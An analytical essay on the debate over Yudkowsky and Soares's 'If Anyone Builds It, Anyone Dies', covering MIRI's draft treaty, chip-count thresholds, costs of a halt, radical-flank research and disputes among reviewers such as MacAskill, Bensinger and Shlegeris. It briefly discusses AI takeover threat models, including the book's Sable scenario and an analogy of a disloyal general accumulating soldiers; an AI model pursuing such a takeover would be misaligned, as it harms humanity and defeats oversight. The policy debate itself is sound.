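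Even a complete halt would reduce the leaders' advantage. Under MIRI's November draft, a developer with approval could still train models using up to 10²⁴ FLOP, so anyone below that level could reach it. Staff would change jobs and methods would leak. If the treaty collapsed after ten years, more groups might start from roughly the same place.

The draft's withdrawal terms are meant to prevent this by requiring a country to give up its large clusters before it leaves. They would probably work against a small country, but if the United States or China decided to leave, it's hard to see who would make it hand over its chips.

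MacAskill also had a less familiar worry about timing. He said he was fairly agnostic about whether it would be better at the moment to speed AI up or slow it down, and that he changed his mind often but leaned slightly towards speeding up. He expected an intelligence explosion once AIs can do AI research. He reasoned that if it starts while chips are still scarce, fewer AIs can do research at once and further progress has to wait for new factories and data centres, whereas if it starts when chips are plentiful, better software alone could carry it much further. He also thought an earlier start would alert society sooner and draw more effort into alignment.

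To illustrate, he imagined that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, had discovered algorithms as efficient as the human brain. He thought this would have been good, because AI would then have advanced only as fast as people could build computers, which is slower and easier to control than improving software. A commenter thought the explosion would still have gathered speed, and would have started before anybody had considered the alignment problem. The commenter added that after a few decades, humans might have lost control without noticing.

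This worry is a strong objection to a halt that stops training runs but lets chip factories keep producing. Chips would pile up, and if the halt failed, whoever resumed would have far more of them than before. The worry applies less to the book's treaty, because states could also stop making new chips and the treaty would restrict research on algorithms. But if a government chose only to track new chips, the stockpile that MacAskill fears would still grow.

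### War and concentrated power

The treaty would be harder to get around if its members were prepared to destroy a rival's data centre. Soares told The Spectator that states should back the treaty with military force. As a last resort, he said, they should be ready to bomb data centres even in a rogue state with nuclear weapons, because "otherwise you die".

A reviewer from outside the safety field wrote in *The end is nigh*, in The Spectator, that the plan had a huge chance of starting a nuclear war, "saving AI the job". The reviewer didn't believe that the great powers would trust one another to keep their promises, or that China would stand by while America attacked North Korea over AI research. The review makes the plan sound quicker to use force than it is, because Yudkowsky and Soares would try diplomacy and sanctions first. But North Korea is a good example of a remaining risk. The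 November draft's promise not to treat a strike as aggression could help prevent a war between two members, but a nuclear-armed state that never signed might reasonably think it was under attack.

If a halt has to hold against an unwilling state, its members must either tolerate cheating or risk a war to stop it. A voluntary pause avoids that risk but leaves members with no way to stop a state that cheats. So the more members do to prevent leaks, the more reason other states have to fear them.

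MacAskill had another fear about power, which was that people persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares would make bad trade-offs. One example was "intense centralisation of AI development", which could make it easier for a small group of humans to seize control. He counted coups and the concentration of power among several challenges as serious as AI takeover, and he didn't want plans for preventing takeover to make them worse. He was objecting to where the book's message might lead and didn't point to a clause in the treaty.

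As written, the treaty would stop frontier development everywhere, so no government would be allowed a centralised project that it could use to take over. But states would move their chips into a small number of declared data centres, so a government that decided to break the treaty would already have a large stock of chips in known places on its own territory.

Harms, who described himself as broadly libertarian, addressed the related fear of a "global surveillance state", which he said he didn't want. He thought governments could track chips while leaving almost everyone's privacy almost entirely intact. They already have to make sure that random people aren't building nuclear weapons, and he expected them to need similar powers over laboratories that could engineer bioweapons. This is a reasonable answer about ordinary people's privacy, but it leaves open what would stop the governments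 in charge of the chips from misusing them.

MIRI's later draft doesn't solve this either. It makes the problem worse by giving the United States and China vetoes, which either could use to block a surprise inspection at home. Once researchers agree that they know how to build superintelligence safely and the halt can end, somebody also has to decide who may build it, and those two governments would be in the best position to choose themselves.

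### What stopping would cost

Collier wrote that mainstream safety organisations think the chip limits are impossible to implement and would "tank the global economy" if implemented. She gave no further argument for this. Harms found the claim very strange and asked what the mechanism was supposed to be.

He pointed out that hardly anyone keeps such chips at home, since eight of them cost more than $200,000. They are specialised for AI and need a data centre's power and cooling, so tracking them would have little effect on other computing. People would also keep their existing AI, and he thought that learning to use it would alone bring more change than the world once saw in generations.

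Harms then set out a stronger version of Collier's objection. If the next generation of AI would produce huge gains without killing anyone, not building it would leave people much poorer than they could have been. He accepted the logic but said nobody could know the premise was true. He also thought it was wrong to describe missing out on gains as wrecking the economy, since nobody would become poorer than they already were. He said Nvidia's shares would fall, and probably those of other technology companies, but that those prices reflected expectations that hadn't yet come true. Collier answered other parts of his post but didn't return to this one.

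Harms had the stronger argument, at least about chip monitoring, but he dealt with the rest too quickly. When investors' expectations collapse, companies cancel construction and orders, lay people off and fail to repay loans, so some people would become poorer. The number depends on how much of the economy has been built around future models, so the treaty becomes more expensive the longer governments wait to sign it. Existing models would also gradually fall behind on new software, new research and current events, because under the November draft developers could retrain them only slightly.

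The size of the loss also depends on whether useful AI can be separated from dangerous AI. In The Argument, Piper suggested that most intelligent disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about this question. Her readers were imagining a much better ChatGPT that could help cure cancer without having long-term goals of its own, not a hostile superintelligence that people would build and then outwit. She complained that the book assumes such a system is impossible in the near term but barely argues for that assumption. If it is possible, a limit on training compute would prohibit it along with the dangerous kind, and the treaty's exceptions for medical technology would recover only part of the loss.

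According to Mowshowitz, Wildeford also warned in his review about the downsides of shutting development down, and he found the book's central claims overconfident. Wildeford was "very optimistic" about the future people could create with superintelligence. He still called the book "a much-needed missing piece", because he thought people also needed a healthy dose of paranoia to survive and hadn't developed enough of it.

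How much his warning should count depends on the risk one starts with. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if development continues, *s* the chance if it halts first, and *c* the fraction of a good future's value that the halt would cost. The cost includes people who die of diseases that AI might have cured, and any chance that enforcing the halt leads to war or tyranny. The halt is worth it if

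(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) > 1 − *r*.

A halt that cut the risk from 95% to 50% would be worth having even if it reduced the value of a good future by almost 90%. If it cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the reduction would have to be less than about 5%. MacAskill had put the risk from AI at between 1% and 10%. At 2%, near the bottom of his range, halving the risk would justify a reduction of only about 1%.

Given their other beliefs, Yudkowsky and Soares could be badly wrong about the treaty's costs and still be right to want it. Someone who shares Wildeford's hopes for AI and has a much lower estimate of the danger can't ignore those costs.

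People with lower estimates of the risk could still favour a halt. Mowshowitz said that if he put the risk at only 10–20%, as another reviewer did, he would still want people to hold off on building superintelligence for a while, provided there was a way to manage that. Bensinger compared building it to boarding a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. He said nobody would let their family board, unless perhaps it was the last plane out of a war zone, and even then they would be desperate to find another way out.

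The comparison shows that the two sides disagree about how dangerous it is to wait. Staying on the ground does little harm in peacetime but may be fatal in a war zone. MIRI thinks people can comfortably wait several decades for AI. Those who stress the downsides of waiting think it has dangers too, though few would compare it to staying in a war zone.

### The eight-chip limit

Shlegeris objected to the book's specific proposals. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban or restrict clusters "perhaps as small as 8 GPUs!" (A GPU is a chip used for AI and computer graphics.) He had heard that the website went into more detail, but he thought the proposals themselves were not very good interventions to push for, and that "relatively incremental interventions" looked much more promising.

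In the later discussion of MacAskill's review, Bensinger asked Shlegeris which ways of keeping a slowdown possible seemed promising to him. Bensinger said that if they both wanted that option, he felt silly arguing about other things first. He argued that the monitoring proposed in the book would preserve the option even for people who thought a halt would probably never be necessary. This is a good argument for registering chips and inspecting data centres, and it doesn't require anyone to agree that training should stop now or that the limit should be eight chips.

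One LessWrong reader thought the book's website understated the burden of the limit. According to the page, the most advanced AI chips were tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, but that figure compared them with ordinary processors. People would first run into the limit with powerful graphics cards sold for gaming and desktop work, and the reader doubted that AI chips outperformed those cards by nearly as much.

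A contributor to the page agreed about the graphics cards. The difference between an H100 and a top consumer card was not a thousandfold and was probably less than tenfold. Some desktop GPUs sold for AI were within a factor of three of the H100 on most measures, and the contributor expected the treaty to control them. But they thought the comparison with ordinary computers was also fair, because restricting the best graphics cards would be tolerable, while restricting laptops would be impossible. The draft treaty left a technical body to decide what counted as an AI chip.

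If that body counted weaker chips in proportion to their power, and a desktop GPU counted as a third of an H100, 24 of them would reach the book's limit and 48 would reach the sixteen-chip limit in MIRI's drafts. If each counted as a tenth, the figures would be 80 and 160. No ordinary gamer has that many, but a university laboratory or a small company might, and it would have to accept inspections even though it was nowhere near building a frontier model.

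Raising the limit would spare these users but weaken the ban on large training runs. Under the assumptions used earlier for eight H100s, a hundred H100s could reach the November draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over nine months, and a thousand in about a month. If governments monitored only clusters of more than a thousand chips, which would be much easier to find, anyone with slightly fewer could repeatedly exceed that ceiling undetected. The exact threshold can be adjusted, but a halt that relies on limiting training compute will need to set it somewhere in the tens of chips or find another way to monitor smaller clusters.

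The November draft therefore addresses only some of the objections to the book's design. It has a higher threshold and narrower research restrictions, but no threshold would resolve Shlegeris's main objection, which was about what to work on.

### People who liked the ban more than the book

Piper agreed with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote and had been arguing with Yudkowsky about the other half for years. She was exasperated that she had to reconstruct so much of their argument. She wrote in The Argument that she would have been content to call the book bad if it weren't so important. Reading it left her as uncertain as before about whether people could shape an AI's goals.

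Yet she ended her review by saying that nobody should be building superintelligence. She thought companies trying to build it were gambling with everyone's future, and saw no reason for a democratic society to let them. If Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, she wrote, people wouldn't spend much time discussing whether it was exaggerating its progress. If she were running for president in 2028, she would say that no company has the right to hand humanity's future over to AIs, and that the United States should work with other countries to make sure they don't build superintelligence either.

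She could reach this conclusion without the book's certainty because her argument is about consent. If an AI company is imposing a serious risk of death on people who never agreed to it, a government can forbid this without first showing that the risk is 98%. A commenter on *I enjoyed most of IABIED* thought the immature state of alignment research was enough to justify a moratorium, whether or not the book was right about how alien an AI's goals would be.

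Other readers combined the two judgements differently. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, recommended the book and accepted that building superintelligence with current understanding would be profoundly dangerous. He didn't find its solutions very persuasive, and he doubted that superintelligence was as close as the companies claimed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the American military's Joint AI Center, was sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but said that the book's "important proposals for global guardrails" deserved serious consideration. His remark appeared among the endorsements on the book's website, which were probably selected for being favourable.

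Piper's version of a ban is easier to agree with than the treaty partly because she leaves out the difficult details of enforcement. She would forbid companies to build superintelligence. Inspectors can check how many chips are running and for how long, but they can't tell whether a training run will produce superintelligence. A government that wanted to enforce her rule would therefore soon have to limit the number of chips.

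## Whether demanding a ban helps or hurts smaller reforms

A demand for a treaty can affect policy even if no government signs one, because politicians, donors and voters hear it alongside other AI proposals. MacAskill worried that it would make those proposals harder to pursue, while Arnold and Mowshowitz thought it could well make them easier.

### Everything and the kitchen sink

In the exchange that followed his review, MacAskill described the strategy he wished the book had recommended. He called the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high" (for example, 1% to 40%) and wanted an "everything and the kitchen sink" response. This meant incremental technical and policy measures short of a halt, such as testing rules, company safeguards and ways to slow development later. He thought there were many such measures, that each would help a bit, and that many were easy wins. As he understood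 it, Christiano, Greenblatt and Shlegeris had much the same strategy in mind, though they were more pessimistic than he was.

He feared that people persuaded by the book would neglect the easier wins, or make bad trade-offs such as centralising AI development. Others might give up, believing that only a ban lasting decades could save them and that it would never happen. He said gloomy messages about climate change already had this effect on some people. He offered no evidence that it was happening with AI, and he didn't think the danger of defeatism justified misleading the public about one's views. He was "pretty agnostic" about whether Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign was good or bad for the world overall.

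MacAskill's most concrete example was a 2024 conversation in which he urged someone to start funding AI safety. This person took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled the field's philanthropic money. He failed to persuade them because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they were sure would never happen, and they were annoyed to keep hearing what they considered such a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big part of the reason.

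If he guessed right, the article prevented a very large donation. But this is one conversation from before the book came out, and MacAskill told the story to explain why the subject bothered him so much. The potential donor might have found another reason to refuse. MacAskill would also be less likely to hear about anyone who read the article and quietly started giving money.

Not everyone who dismisses a halt makes the donor's mistake. The Substack essay *Building Political Superintelligence* mocks protesters for demanding an international pause that "literally everyone knows will never happen", and in the next sentence complains about people who ignore "commonsense guardrails". Like the donor, the essay is only one example.

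MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference. A commenter asked in reply why anyone should be confident that the other work would be enough. The commenter said MacAskill's easier wins weren't wins, and doubted they would bring the risk of takeover below 50%, let alone to a comfortable 0.1%.

But MacAskill's argument doesn't require incremental measures to be enough. A measure that cuts the risk from 90% to 80% still leaves everyone in great danger, but it adds as much to the chance of survival as one that cuts the risk from 10% to zero. The commenter's question is a good reply to people who think incremental measures make a ban unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the measures aren't worth taking.

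### The watchman and the dragons

Nomads Vagabonds, the pseudonymous writer of a newsletter on AI policy, made a more combative case for compromise. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the writer in effect endorsed the book's first two parts but strongly opposed the demands in the third. The writer compares Yudkowsky and Soares to a watchman who warns of dragons, insists on very strong defences and rejects all the cheaper ones. The writer argues that people who really expect an apocalypse should make whatever compromises help them win, and should stay inside the Overton window because "even a 1% reduction in risk is worth pursuing".

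The writer borrowed part of this argument from the journalist Ezra Klein, who thinks Democrats facing what they see as a crisis should give ground on some issues to win elections. Mowshowitz replied that this works for Democrats because a compromise candidate who wins still protects most of what they care about, whereas a limited defence against AI protects nobody if it doesn't stop the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think the measures that are now politically acceptable would hardly change the outcome, so they would rather take a chance on persuading people to do what would work.

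Mowshowitz called the question "a math problem" and thought smaller changes could make a bigger difference than Yudkowsky and Soares believed. He advised people who agreed with him to say so and work for those changes, while adding that they would also support a ban.

The claim that a 1% reduction in extinction risk is worth some trouble is true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between smaller reforms and a ban. If the risk is 10%, cutting it to 9.9% would save about eight million people in expectation. By the same reasoning, a small chance of a ban by treaty could be worth even more.

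### A worked comparison

Suppose a ban has a 5% chance of adoption and would remove all the risk, while a package of incremental measures has a 50% chance. The expected reduction is the chance of adoption multiplied by the share of the risk that the policy removes. With made-up figures for a strong package and a weak one, the results are:

| Policy | Chance of adoption | Share of risk removed if adopted | Expected share removed | If the risk starts at 95% | If the risk starts at 5% |
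|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 5% | 100% | 5% | 4.75 points | 0.25 points |
| Strong incremental package | 50% | 30% | 15% | 14.25 points | 0.75 points |
| Weak incremental package | 50% | 2% | 1% | 0.95 points | 0.05 points |

The strong package reduces expected risk three times as much as the ban, and the ban reduces it five times as much as the weak package. These ratios are the same whether the starting risk is 95% or 5%, because every row is multiplied by it. Yudkowsky and MacAskill could therefore rank the options in the same order while disagreeing enormously about the starting risk. With these chances of adoption, a package beats the ban if it removes more than a tenth of the risk.

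People who think alignment is close to hopeless tend to put the starting risk very high and also expect testing rules and company safeguards to achieve very little. This makes the disagreement about strategy look like a disagreement about the overall chance of doom, when it depends mostly on how much people think small measures can achieve. The chance of adoption also matters, since a ban with a 20% chance of being adopted would beat even the strong package.

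The starting risk stops cancelling once the ban has a cost. Suppose a ban would use up 10% of the value of a good future, and the incremental measures are free. If *R* is the starting risk, campaigning for the ban is worth

0.05 × (*R* − 0.10),

while the weak package is worth 0.01 × *R*. The ban comes out ahead only if *R* is above 12.5%. At 95% it is still more than four times as good as the weak package, but at 5% it does more harm than good. The strong package beats the ban at any level of risk.

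A badly designed rule can make things worse, so even the weak package's 2% is not guaranteed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator who sets minimum safety standards for the company that builds a general-purpose AI, for the specialist firms that use it, or for both. Weak rules that applied only to the specialists could reduce safety, while stronger rules for both the company and the specialists could leave both better off than no regulation. The model treats safety as a general quality of a product, so it offers little evidence about takeover. Its results do suggest that people who favour incremental measures shouldn't assume that whatever is easiest to pass will help a bit.

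Advocates can pursue more than one row of the table. If the ban and the strong package have independent chances of adoption, pursuing both removes 5% + (0.95 × 15%), or about 19% of the risk, compared with 15% for the package alone. But MacAskill worries that demanding a ban will make the package less likely to pass. On these figures, the campaign for a ban would do more harm than good if it lowered the package's chance from 50% to below about 35%. The less likely the ban is, the smaller the drop needed for the campaign to do net harm. If the ban had only a 1% chance, a drop to 47% would be enough.

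### Moving the Overton window

Arnold thought demanding a ban would help smaller reforms. He wrote that political groups commonly have an extreme wing and a less extreme one that help each other, as with Malcolm X and Martin Luther King. Someone who wants international coordination short of a shutdown can point to Yudkowsky, say they aren't sure about him, and then ask for what they want.

He didn't think a milder version of the book would have had the same effect. In his view, people change the Overton window by committing fully, with conviction and a style of their own, and a slightly louder version of the usual careful case doesn't work. He said Yudkowsky and Soares had already spent about eight years toning themselves down because people told them they were bad at public relations. As they saw it, OpenAI co-opted effective altruism and started a race as a result.

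Mowshowitz added that many movements had achieved huge social changes by asking for things outside the Overton window. He cited the abolition of slavery as a good change, and Communism and Fascism as bad ones. These cases show that the approach can work, but a fair test would also include the movements that made extreme demands and failed, most of which are hard to remember.

Opponents can also use an extreme demand to discredit people who want smaller reforms. One LessWrong commenter imagined an AI company paying for a news article that linked peaceful AI protesters with environmental vandals. Mowshowitz accepted that people would try to attribute the most extreme view to all their opponents, but said they were already doing so and could always find or invent an extremist if they needed one. He is probably right about committed lobbyists, but his argument applies less well to people like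 MacAskill's donor, who had no wish to discredit AI safety and still got the wrong idea.

The book may also draw attention away from more measured arguments. A commenter on Arnold's post complained that LessWrong already rewarded sensational claims and that the book made this worse. The commenter saw little point in writing a more measured case that few people would read or learn from. Arnold agreed that measured arguments were at a disadvantage but thought they were still worth writing.

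### Experiments on radical flanks

A movement's radicals can help or hurt its moderates, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they make the whole movement look unreasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this with two online experiments. The 1,116 people in the first experiment read about two animal rights groups, and the 1,656 in the second read about two climate groups. Within each experiment, everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate. The researchers varied the first group's goals and tactics separately, which earlier studies had not done. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over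 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Average support for the moderate climate group, on a 100-point scale, was:

| First group's goal | Peaceful tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all use within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

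Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 3.8 points overall, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. The animal rights experiment found a similar increase of 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. People saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. In the climate experiment, the radical goal made a difference of only half a point, which could easily be chance. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public learns more about a group from its actions than from its stated aims.

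This complicates Arnold's argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares make radical demands through conventional means, a book and a draft treaty. An Effective Altruism Forum user who had taken part in both animal and AI activism similarly described PauseAI, a group that protests for a halt, as moderate in its tactics if not its demands. The treaty's airstrikes, which some readers might see as a radical tactic, are something Yudkowsky and Soares want states to threaten, not something activists are doing.

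The bottom left cell of the table is therefore the closest match to the book, and the right comparison is with the cell above it. Support for the moderates is 1.8 points higher in the bottom left cell. If the four groups of participants were about equal in size, the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so the true effect could be zero, slightly negative, or as large as the effect of tactics. In the first experiment, a radical goal made people identify more with the moderates but had no clear overall effect on support for them. The increase in identification did not recur in the second experiment.

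In the animal rights experiment, a radical goal lowered support for the group that held it from 4.5 to 2.5 out of seven, while radical tactics lowered it from 3.9 to 3.0. A group that asks for something extreme may lose a lot of support without gaining much for anyone else.

Some features of the experiments also favoured a positive result. People read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast easy to see, and no opponent argued that the groups were really the same. Simpson and colleagues warn that over a longer period the radicals' bad reputation might spread to the moderates. The experiments also increased support for the moderate group but not for climate policies. For AI safety, a better image for moderate organisations is useful mainly if it leads to better policy.

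Evidence from real protests is mixed. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) compared public opinion before and after the protest. An earlier report on the survey, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, gives a sample of 1,415 people. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group (p = 0.004). This is better evidence than reactions to invented groups, but the study did not randomly assign people to hear about the protest. Support for climate policies also rose, but the researchers attributed most of that increase to news coverage of a United Nations climate summit held at the same time.

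A much larger experiment in France found no such benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* reports on a representative sample of 8,001 people, some of whom learned about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The drops were larger for more extreme actions, and a more moderate climate group gained no support.

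Nylund and colleagues ran two smaller studies, in which they gave descriptions of protests to 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Disruptive tactics made people think worse of the protesters, but the researchers found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. Their samples may have been too small to detect an effect that the larger French experiment could.

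All of this research is about other movements, and nearly all of it is about tactics. It gives little reason to expect that a radical demand made peacefully will either help moderates much or hurt them. Officials and donors may respond differently from the public, which matters because a few well-placed people can do more for a testing rule than a small shift in public opinion.

The closest evidence on donors comes from Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect". According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), his study of donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 supported the idea that radicals help moderates. This doesn't prove that radicals increased the donations, because, as Simpson and colleagues point out about this kind of research, activists sometimes turn to radical tactics because a moderate group is already winning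 more attention and support. Civil rights donors also knew they had several organisations to choose from, whereas MacAskill's acquaintance apparently thought there was only one thing to fund.

If that confusion is common, moderates can address it without asking Yudkowsky and Soares to be quiet. Simpson and colleagues think a moderate group might gain more from a radical flank if it openly distances itself from the radicals, which their fictional moderates never did. Shlegeris distanced himself from the book's thesis and its proposed chip limits but still recommended it to general readers. He said incremental measures looked more promising.

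## Whether critics misread the book and should have backed the call to stop

Shlegeris recommended the book despite his objections, and Soares and Bensinger wished more critics had done something similar. They thought several reviewers had misread the book, and that anyone who considered the race to superintelligence insane should have said so rather than only listing disagreements. The longest argument about this followed MacAskill's review and began when Bensinger misread MacAskill.

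### Bensinger's reply

In late September 2025, Bensinger replied on X, where MacAskill had posted his review, and copied the reply to LessWrong. He took MacAskill to reject almost any regulation and tried to work out what else MacAskill must believe. On this reading, MacAskill was betting that AIs doing AI research wouldn't speed things up too much, that the people who built superintelligence would use it wisely, and that several other hopeful assumptions would also hold. Bensinger didn't see how anyone could be more than 90% sure that all of them would hold, which left at least a 10% chance of ruin. He wrote that someone who really saw the world this way should at least be arguing "with a different mood".

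Bensinger also thought MacAskill had misread the book, because its argument that companies will fail to correct an AI's goals depends much more on later chapters than on the comparison with evolution. MacAskill had also cited gradual progress in reply to the book, but Bensinger considered its story of Sable a gradual takeoff. He said the authors had based Sable's sixteen-hour run on OpenAI's o3 model, which had recently made a similar advance on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI.

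Gradual progress didn't reassure Bensinger. He compared relying on it to saying that a general can never stage a coup because he gets only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general has enough soldiers, and earlier tests of his loyalty may be a poor guide to what he will do then. Bensinger thought a slow takeoff improved the odds about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He also doubted that anyone could count on a slow takeoff. In 2018, even Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%. In 2022 Christiano said he might go up to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he then lost.

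The example of the general supports Harms's point that gradual progress can still end in a single decisive try. The cliff comparison also assumes people would learn very little of use on the way, which MacAskill denied.

### "A ridiculous straw man"

Shlegeris messaged Bensinger about the post, and Bensinger later published their conversation. Shlegeris thought the description of MacAskill's views was "a ridiculous straw man". He had first suspected a mixture of dishonesty and carelessness, then decided that Bensinger was genuinely confused. He asked how Bensinger had interpreted MacAskill's sentence "I think the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important."

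Bensinger had hardly noticed it. He still partly thought of MacAskill as someone who wanted effective altruists to nudge long-term social trends, and such a person might politely call a one-in-10,000 risk "enormously important". Shlegeris believed MacAskill put the risk at more like 5% and considered the AI companies reckless.

Shlegeris thought that when someone says things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, people at MIRI often mistake this for a plan that is supposed to guarantee a good outcome. He thought Bensinger had done this with MacAskill's remarks about using each generation of AI to align the next. Shlegeris took those remarks as a point that the book had failed to address.

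Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident. He said he should have set out the possible positions and asked MacAskill to choose, instead of arguing with his best guess at MacAskill's view. But he still thought MacAskill had been "unvirtuously cagey or spin-y about his views", and that most readers of the review would be misled in the same direction. He listed points on which MacAskill now seemed to agree with MIRI: the situation was crazy, the companies were wildly irresponsible, governments should monitor compute extensively, and the world might at some point want a halt. MIRI cared far more about these points than about whether the risk was 20–50% or worse.

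Shlegeris accepted that the weaker claims mattered most for decisions. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose to build their book around a much stronger claim, that superintelligence, on current trends, is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. Shlegeris thought a reviewer could reasonably respond to the claim they emphasised "rather than different claims that you could have chosen to emphasize".

Bensinger didn't object to critics doing that, but he wanted them to tell readers about the agreement as well, especially in a review that more than 100,000 people had seen on X. He said he would have felt dramatically better about the review if MacAskill had added a single sentence about the value of being able to slow AI down later.

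These two norms are compatible, and both apply to authors as well as reviewers. MacAskill could have included a sentence on where he agreed with MIRI, and Yudkowsky and Soares could have said more plainly that a 10% risk would justify stopping, as MIRI's governance team did two months later.

### MacAskill's answer

MacAskill agreed in his reply that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He wrote that he had never wanted governments to sit back or companies to race. He also expected progress to speed up a great deal, rather than only a little, when AIs do AI research, and he called this the key challenge. His best guess was that full automation would fit three to five years of progress at current rates into one year, and he gave a 10–20% chance to a much larger intelligence explosion. Bensinger had accused him of putting all of humanity's eggs in one basket. MacAskill thought the book came closer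 to doing that, since he wanted to try a bit of everything.

He partly accepted the complaint about mood. Many readers wouldn't know his wider views, so he was happy to say that "the current situation is f-ing crazy". He denied meaning to be cagey. But he had also seen people on X suggest that critics and authors should unite rather than disagree, which he called "a bad road to go down".

MacAskill and Shlegeris both used AI models as neutral readers. To keep his own biases out of the answer, MacAskill had GPT-5 Pro summarise the book and then predict what readers would think it was about. The second summary described it as a "shut-it-all-down-now" manifesto. Shlegeris asked AI models, including Claude, about Bensinger's account of the review, and reported that they found the account inaccurate and unfair. This is a sensible way to check one's own reading, but it can't replace asking people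 who have read the text. Bensinger was also guessing when he assumed that most people would take the review as he did.

### Whether to begin with agreement

Soares had already complained about the same silence. Arnold quoted Soares's post under *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book's title that Arnold had published as Raemon (2025). Soares found it weird that people in AI would "look inward at me and say 'overconfident'" when they could have told the world that they should all be stopped. He pointed out that they could say this without stopping work themselves, and that it wouldn't even be hypocritical if they believed they were locked in a suicide race and had a better chance than the next competitor.

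In the comments, Soares was more sarcastic, describing effective altruists and rationalists who wouldn't promote a book for general readers because it neglected their unpublished plans for pitting AIs against AIs, or their theories about why an AI might keep a few humans alive. Shlegeris said this wasn't at all what he meant and he knew of nobody who had said it. Greenblatt said he drew little optimism from the chance that some people would survive a takeover, and asked whether Soares had ever seen anyone prominent draw optimism from it. Soares apologised for implying that Greenblatt and others like him did. Bensinger had also credited critics with more hope than they had.

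Soares's main complaint doesn't depend on that mistake. Drake Thomas, another commenter, answered it by saying that he argues for whatever his audience is missing. On LessWrong he defends untidy plans for getting AIs to do alignment research, and doesn't add that a halt would be nice because he considers that as obvious as two plus two being four. He tells people who simply think AI is cool that it is insanely dangerous. He thought Soares had a fair point about writing for a broad audience. By that standard, the complaint could apply to MacAskill's post on X, while Shlegeris and Greenblatt were mostly writing for people who already knew their views.

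One commenter, drawing on experience of Washington, thought the exact probability mattered much more to LessWrong users than to policymakers. The commenter expected FBI agents to "rain out of the sky" if the American government believed that AI companies had a 25% chance of killing everyone, and was tempted to commission a poll of national security officials to test this. If the commenter is right, critics who tell officials only that the risk is 25% and not 98% leave out that officials would act on a 25% risk too.

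### Arnold's defence of the title

Arnold argued mainly against people who found the title unreasonable as well as wrong. He suspected that many of them didn't really disagree with the book. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares use "it" to mean an AI that is able to defeat humanity and that people have grown by methods whose results they can't predict. So people don't contradict the thesis if they expect interpretability to make those results predictable in time, or if they expect a careful company to stop before the dangerous training run.

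Greenblatt called this a motte and bailey, meaning that the book's defenders retreat to a narrow claim when challenged and return to a broad one afterwards. Shlegeris had made the same complaint about the qualified and unqualified theses. Arnold admitted that his phrasing was "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish" and decided to edit the post. Greenblatt was right to press him, because if almost every reason for hope is compatible with the thesis, the thesis is easy to defend but little use for predicting what will happen.

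Another defender argued that reviewers were wrong to read the book as arguing for more than 90% confidence in its thesis, when the thesis is simply that everyone would die. Collier had already answered this sort of defence in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, where she wrote that the book explains why current techniques "will necessarily fail, not why they might or could fail". A reader who is persuaded only that they might fail has a legitimate complaint about the argument.

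Arnold defended the authors' honesty more successfully. He compared the book to an imaginary one from the 1950s called "Nuclear War would kill us all". He would have thought its claim false, because some people would probably survive, and he would have valued a critic who corrected its model of nuclear winter. But he wouldn't have thought the authors unreasonable, and he would have considered people who gave them a hard time pedantic. Nanda thought the book was badly overconfident, but he said that Yudkowsky and Soares had committed no "great epistemic sin" and were acting reasonably given their beliefs. He expected the book to do more good than harm.

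Arnold ended his post by asking readers not to "awkwardly distance" themselves from the book just because they would have put things differently. He then demoted this line, explaining that he had written it at five in the morning and that the nuances mattered. Vladimir Nesov replied that the line blurred the difference between supporting a cause and agreeing with a claim. He was willing to endorse policies that people associate with claims he rejects, but he thought people should keep track of even tiny disagreements, because small details add up to large errors and one way of framing a problem can hide facts that another would reveal. In *Asterisk*, Collier had described a "natural temptation" to embrace anything that draws attention to AI risk, but argued that details matter because different accounts of a takeover suggest different research and policies.

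When another reader worried that the community was undermining its own efforts, Arnold said he didn't want to pressure anyone into helping with a media campaign they thought was wrong. He added that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't been trying to cooperate with people who shared their worry but disagreed with their title. This weakens his original plea considerably, and authors who choose a title that many of their allies can't accept should expect those allies to say so.

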